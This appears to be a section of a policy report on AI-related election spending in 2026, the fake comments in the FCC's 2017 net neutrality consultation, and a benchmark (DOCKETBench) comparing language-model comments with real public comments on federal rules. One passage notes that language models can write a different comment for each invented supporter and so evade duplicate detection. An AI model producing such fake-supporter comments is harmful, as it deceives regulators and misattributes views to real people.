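Estimates of the total vary widely because they count different things. The largest one here, from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines AI with cryptocurrency. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts what donors gave rather than what the groups spent.

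| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups together | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 congressional seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs up to 6 November | Gage |

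Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of the industry. Groups that favoured regulation thus spent about $1.60 for every dollar spent by the industry's side. Money supporting either side fails the disclosure test if it passes through groups with hidden donors.

#### What the money bought

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

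After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In one of these, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

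Some groups on the other side did much better. Tomorrow Together, which supports regulating AI and data centres, got the result it wanted in all six of its races, and Guardrails Alliance did the same in all five of its races.

A high success rate can mislead, though, because a group can raise its score by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). The same doubt applies to the safety groups' perfect records. The Democrats won by a landslide, so a group that opposed vulnerable Republicans would have looked effective even if its advertisements had changed no votes.

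Election results also miss some of money's influence, because a legislator who fears a multimillion-dollar campaign may quietly drop a bill. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from this fear, and that its losses have weakened it. Leading the Future may have the same problem. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group started with about $100 million, had just over $20 million left after the election, and had received no new donations in the third quarter.

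### Mass comments and false names

Advocacy groups have long run mass comment campaigns, giving supporters a text to send to an agency. Thousands of people may submit it unchanged or slightly adapted. Tran and colleagues found two nearly identical comments on AI and copyright, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business that serves entertainment companies. Each had changed a few words to describe their own work.

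Signing a prepared text is not dishonest, since the signer may hold the view as firmly as someone who writes their own. But an agency learns little from the thousandth copy except that another person agrees, and research cited by Tran and colleagues found that mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules. Using the names of people who never agreed is dishonest, because the agency then counts supporters who do not exist.

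#### The FCC's 2017 consultation

The largest known case concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2017 the FCC, the US communications regulator, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general investigated and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them, about four in five, were fake.

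Both sides of the net neutrality debate benefited from fake comments. Broadband companies paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, or about 50 cents per comment. The firms running the campaign were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards, but most copied or invented the names and the consent. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

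The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. The FCC's Republican majority had planned the repeal of net neutrality rules before it asked for comments, and approved it in December 2017. Ryan Singel of Stanford University isolated about 800,000 comments that did not come from form letters or bots, and found that 99.7% opposed repeal.

The fraud also attributed comments to real people who hadn't written them, some of whom disagreed with what was said under their names. And it gave officials an excuse to ignore large numbers of genuine comments. An agency can reduce the problem by confirming each email address and labelling duplicates. Stricter identity checks would stop more fraud, but would also discourage people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an AI company's employee who wants to report a danger.

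### Can AI help more people take part?

Language models can now write a different comment for every invented supporter, so software that looks for duplicates may no longer catch a fake campaign. Legislators already had trouble telling machine-written emails from human ones in 2020, when Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the machine-written emails almost as often as the human ones, with a gap of less than two percentage points (*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, 2023).

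The same technology could help people who have something useful to say but struggle to write it in the form officials expect. They might speak English as a second language, or not know that an agency wants comments on a particular section. They can use a model to understand the proposal, find the relevant section and turn a spoken account into a clear letter.

#### Whose claims do the models reproduce?

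Spangher and colleagues tested what models write without such a person to guide them. Their benchmark, DOCKETBench, uses 558 federal rulemakings. They asked five language models how each proposed rule should change and compared the answers with real public comments on those rules.

The models wrote in much the same style as people, but with different content. Without extra help, only 18% to 30% of a model's claims matched one that a human commenter had made. The models' comments also covered nearly the whole proposal, while people concentrated on the parts that mattered to them.

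| Share of claims | Human commenters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Propose modifying the rule | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose it outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Argue from procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The researchers also counted how often a model and a human commenter took the same side when both addressed the same point. GPT-4o-mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with labour unions 38%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less often than with other groups, but more often than the models did. One likely reason is that three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, which the models seldom raised.

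Telling a model to write as a union, a company or an advocacy group changed which side it took, but hardly increased the share of its claims that real people had also made. Giving GPT-5 facts from other comments helped more, raising that share from 18.1% to 24.7%. The researchers concluded that the models lacked information about what these groups wanted, and that instructions could not make up for that gap.

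That is fairly encouraging for people who use a model to help them write, because they can supply the missing information. A warehouse worker can describe an accident that the model could not have known about. But if the worker types only "write a comment opposing this rule", the model may produce a polite procedural letter that asks for small changes. The models in the test are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may represent these groups better.

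The benefit also depends on how officials read the comments. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse them. If these tools favour the same arguments as the models in DOCKETBench, a summary of 100,000 comments could leave out personal experience and flat opposition. Agencies could check for this by having staff compare the summary with a random sample of the original comments, including short ones.

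An AI assistant would do more good by asking commenters a few questions than by making their comments longer. It could ask which part of the proposal affects them, what happened, and what evidence they can attach. Someone with nothing to add beyond support or opposition could then send a single sentence, and the agency could count it as one person's opinion. A model can easily stretch one paragraph to two pages, but if everyone does this, length will stop being a sign of substance and officials will have more to read.
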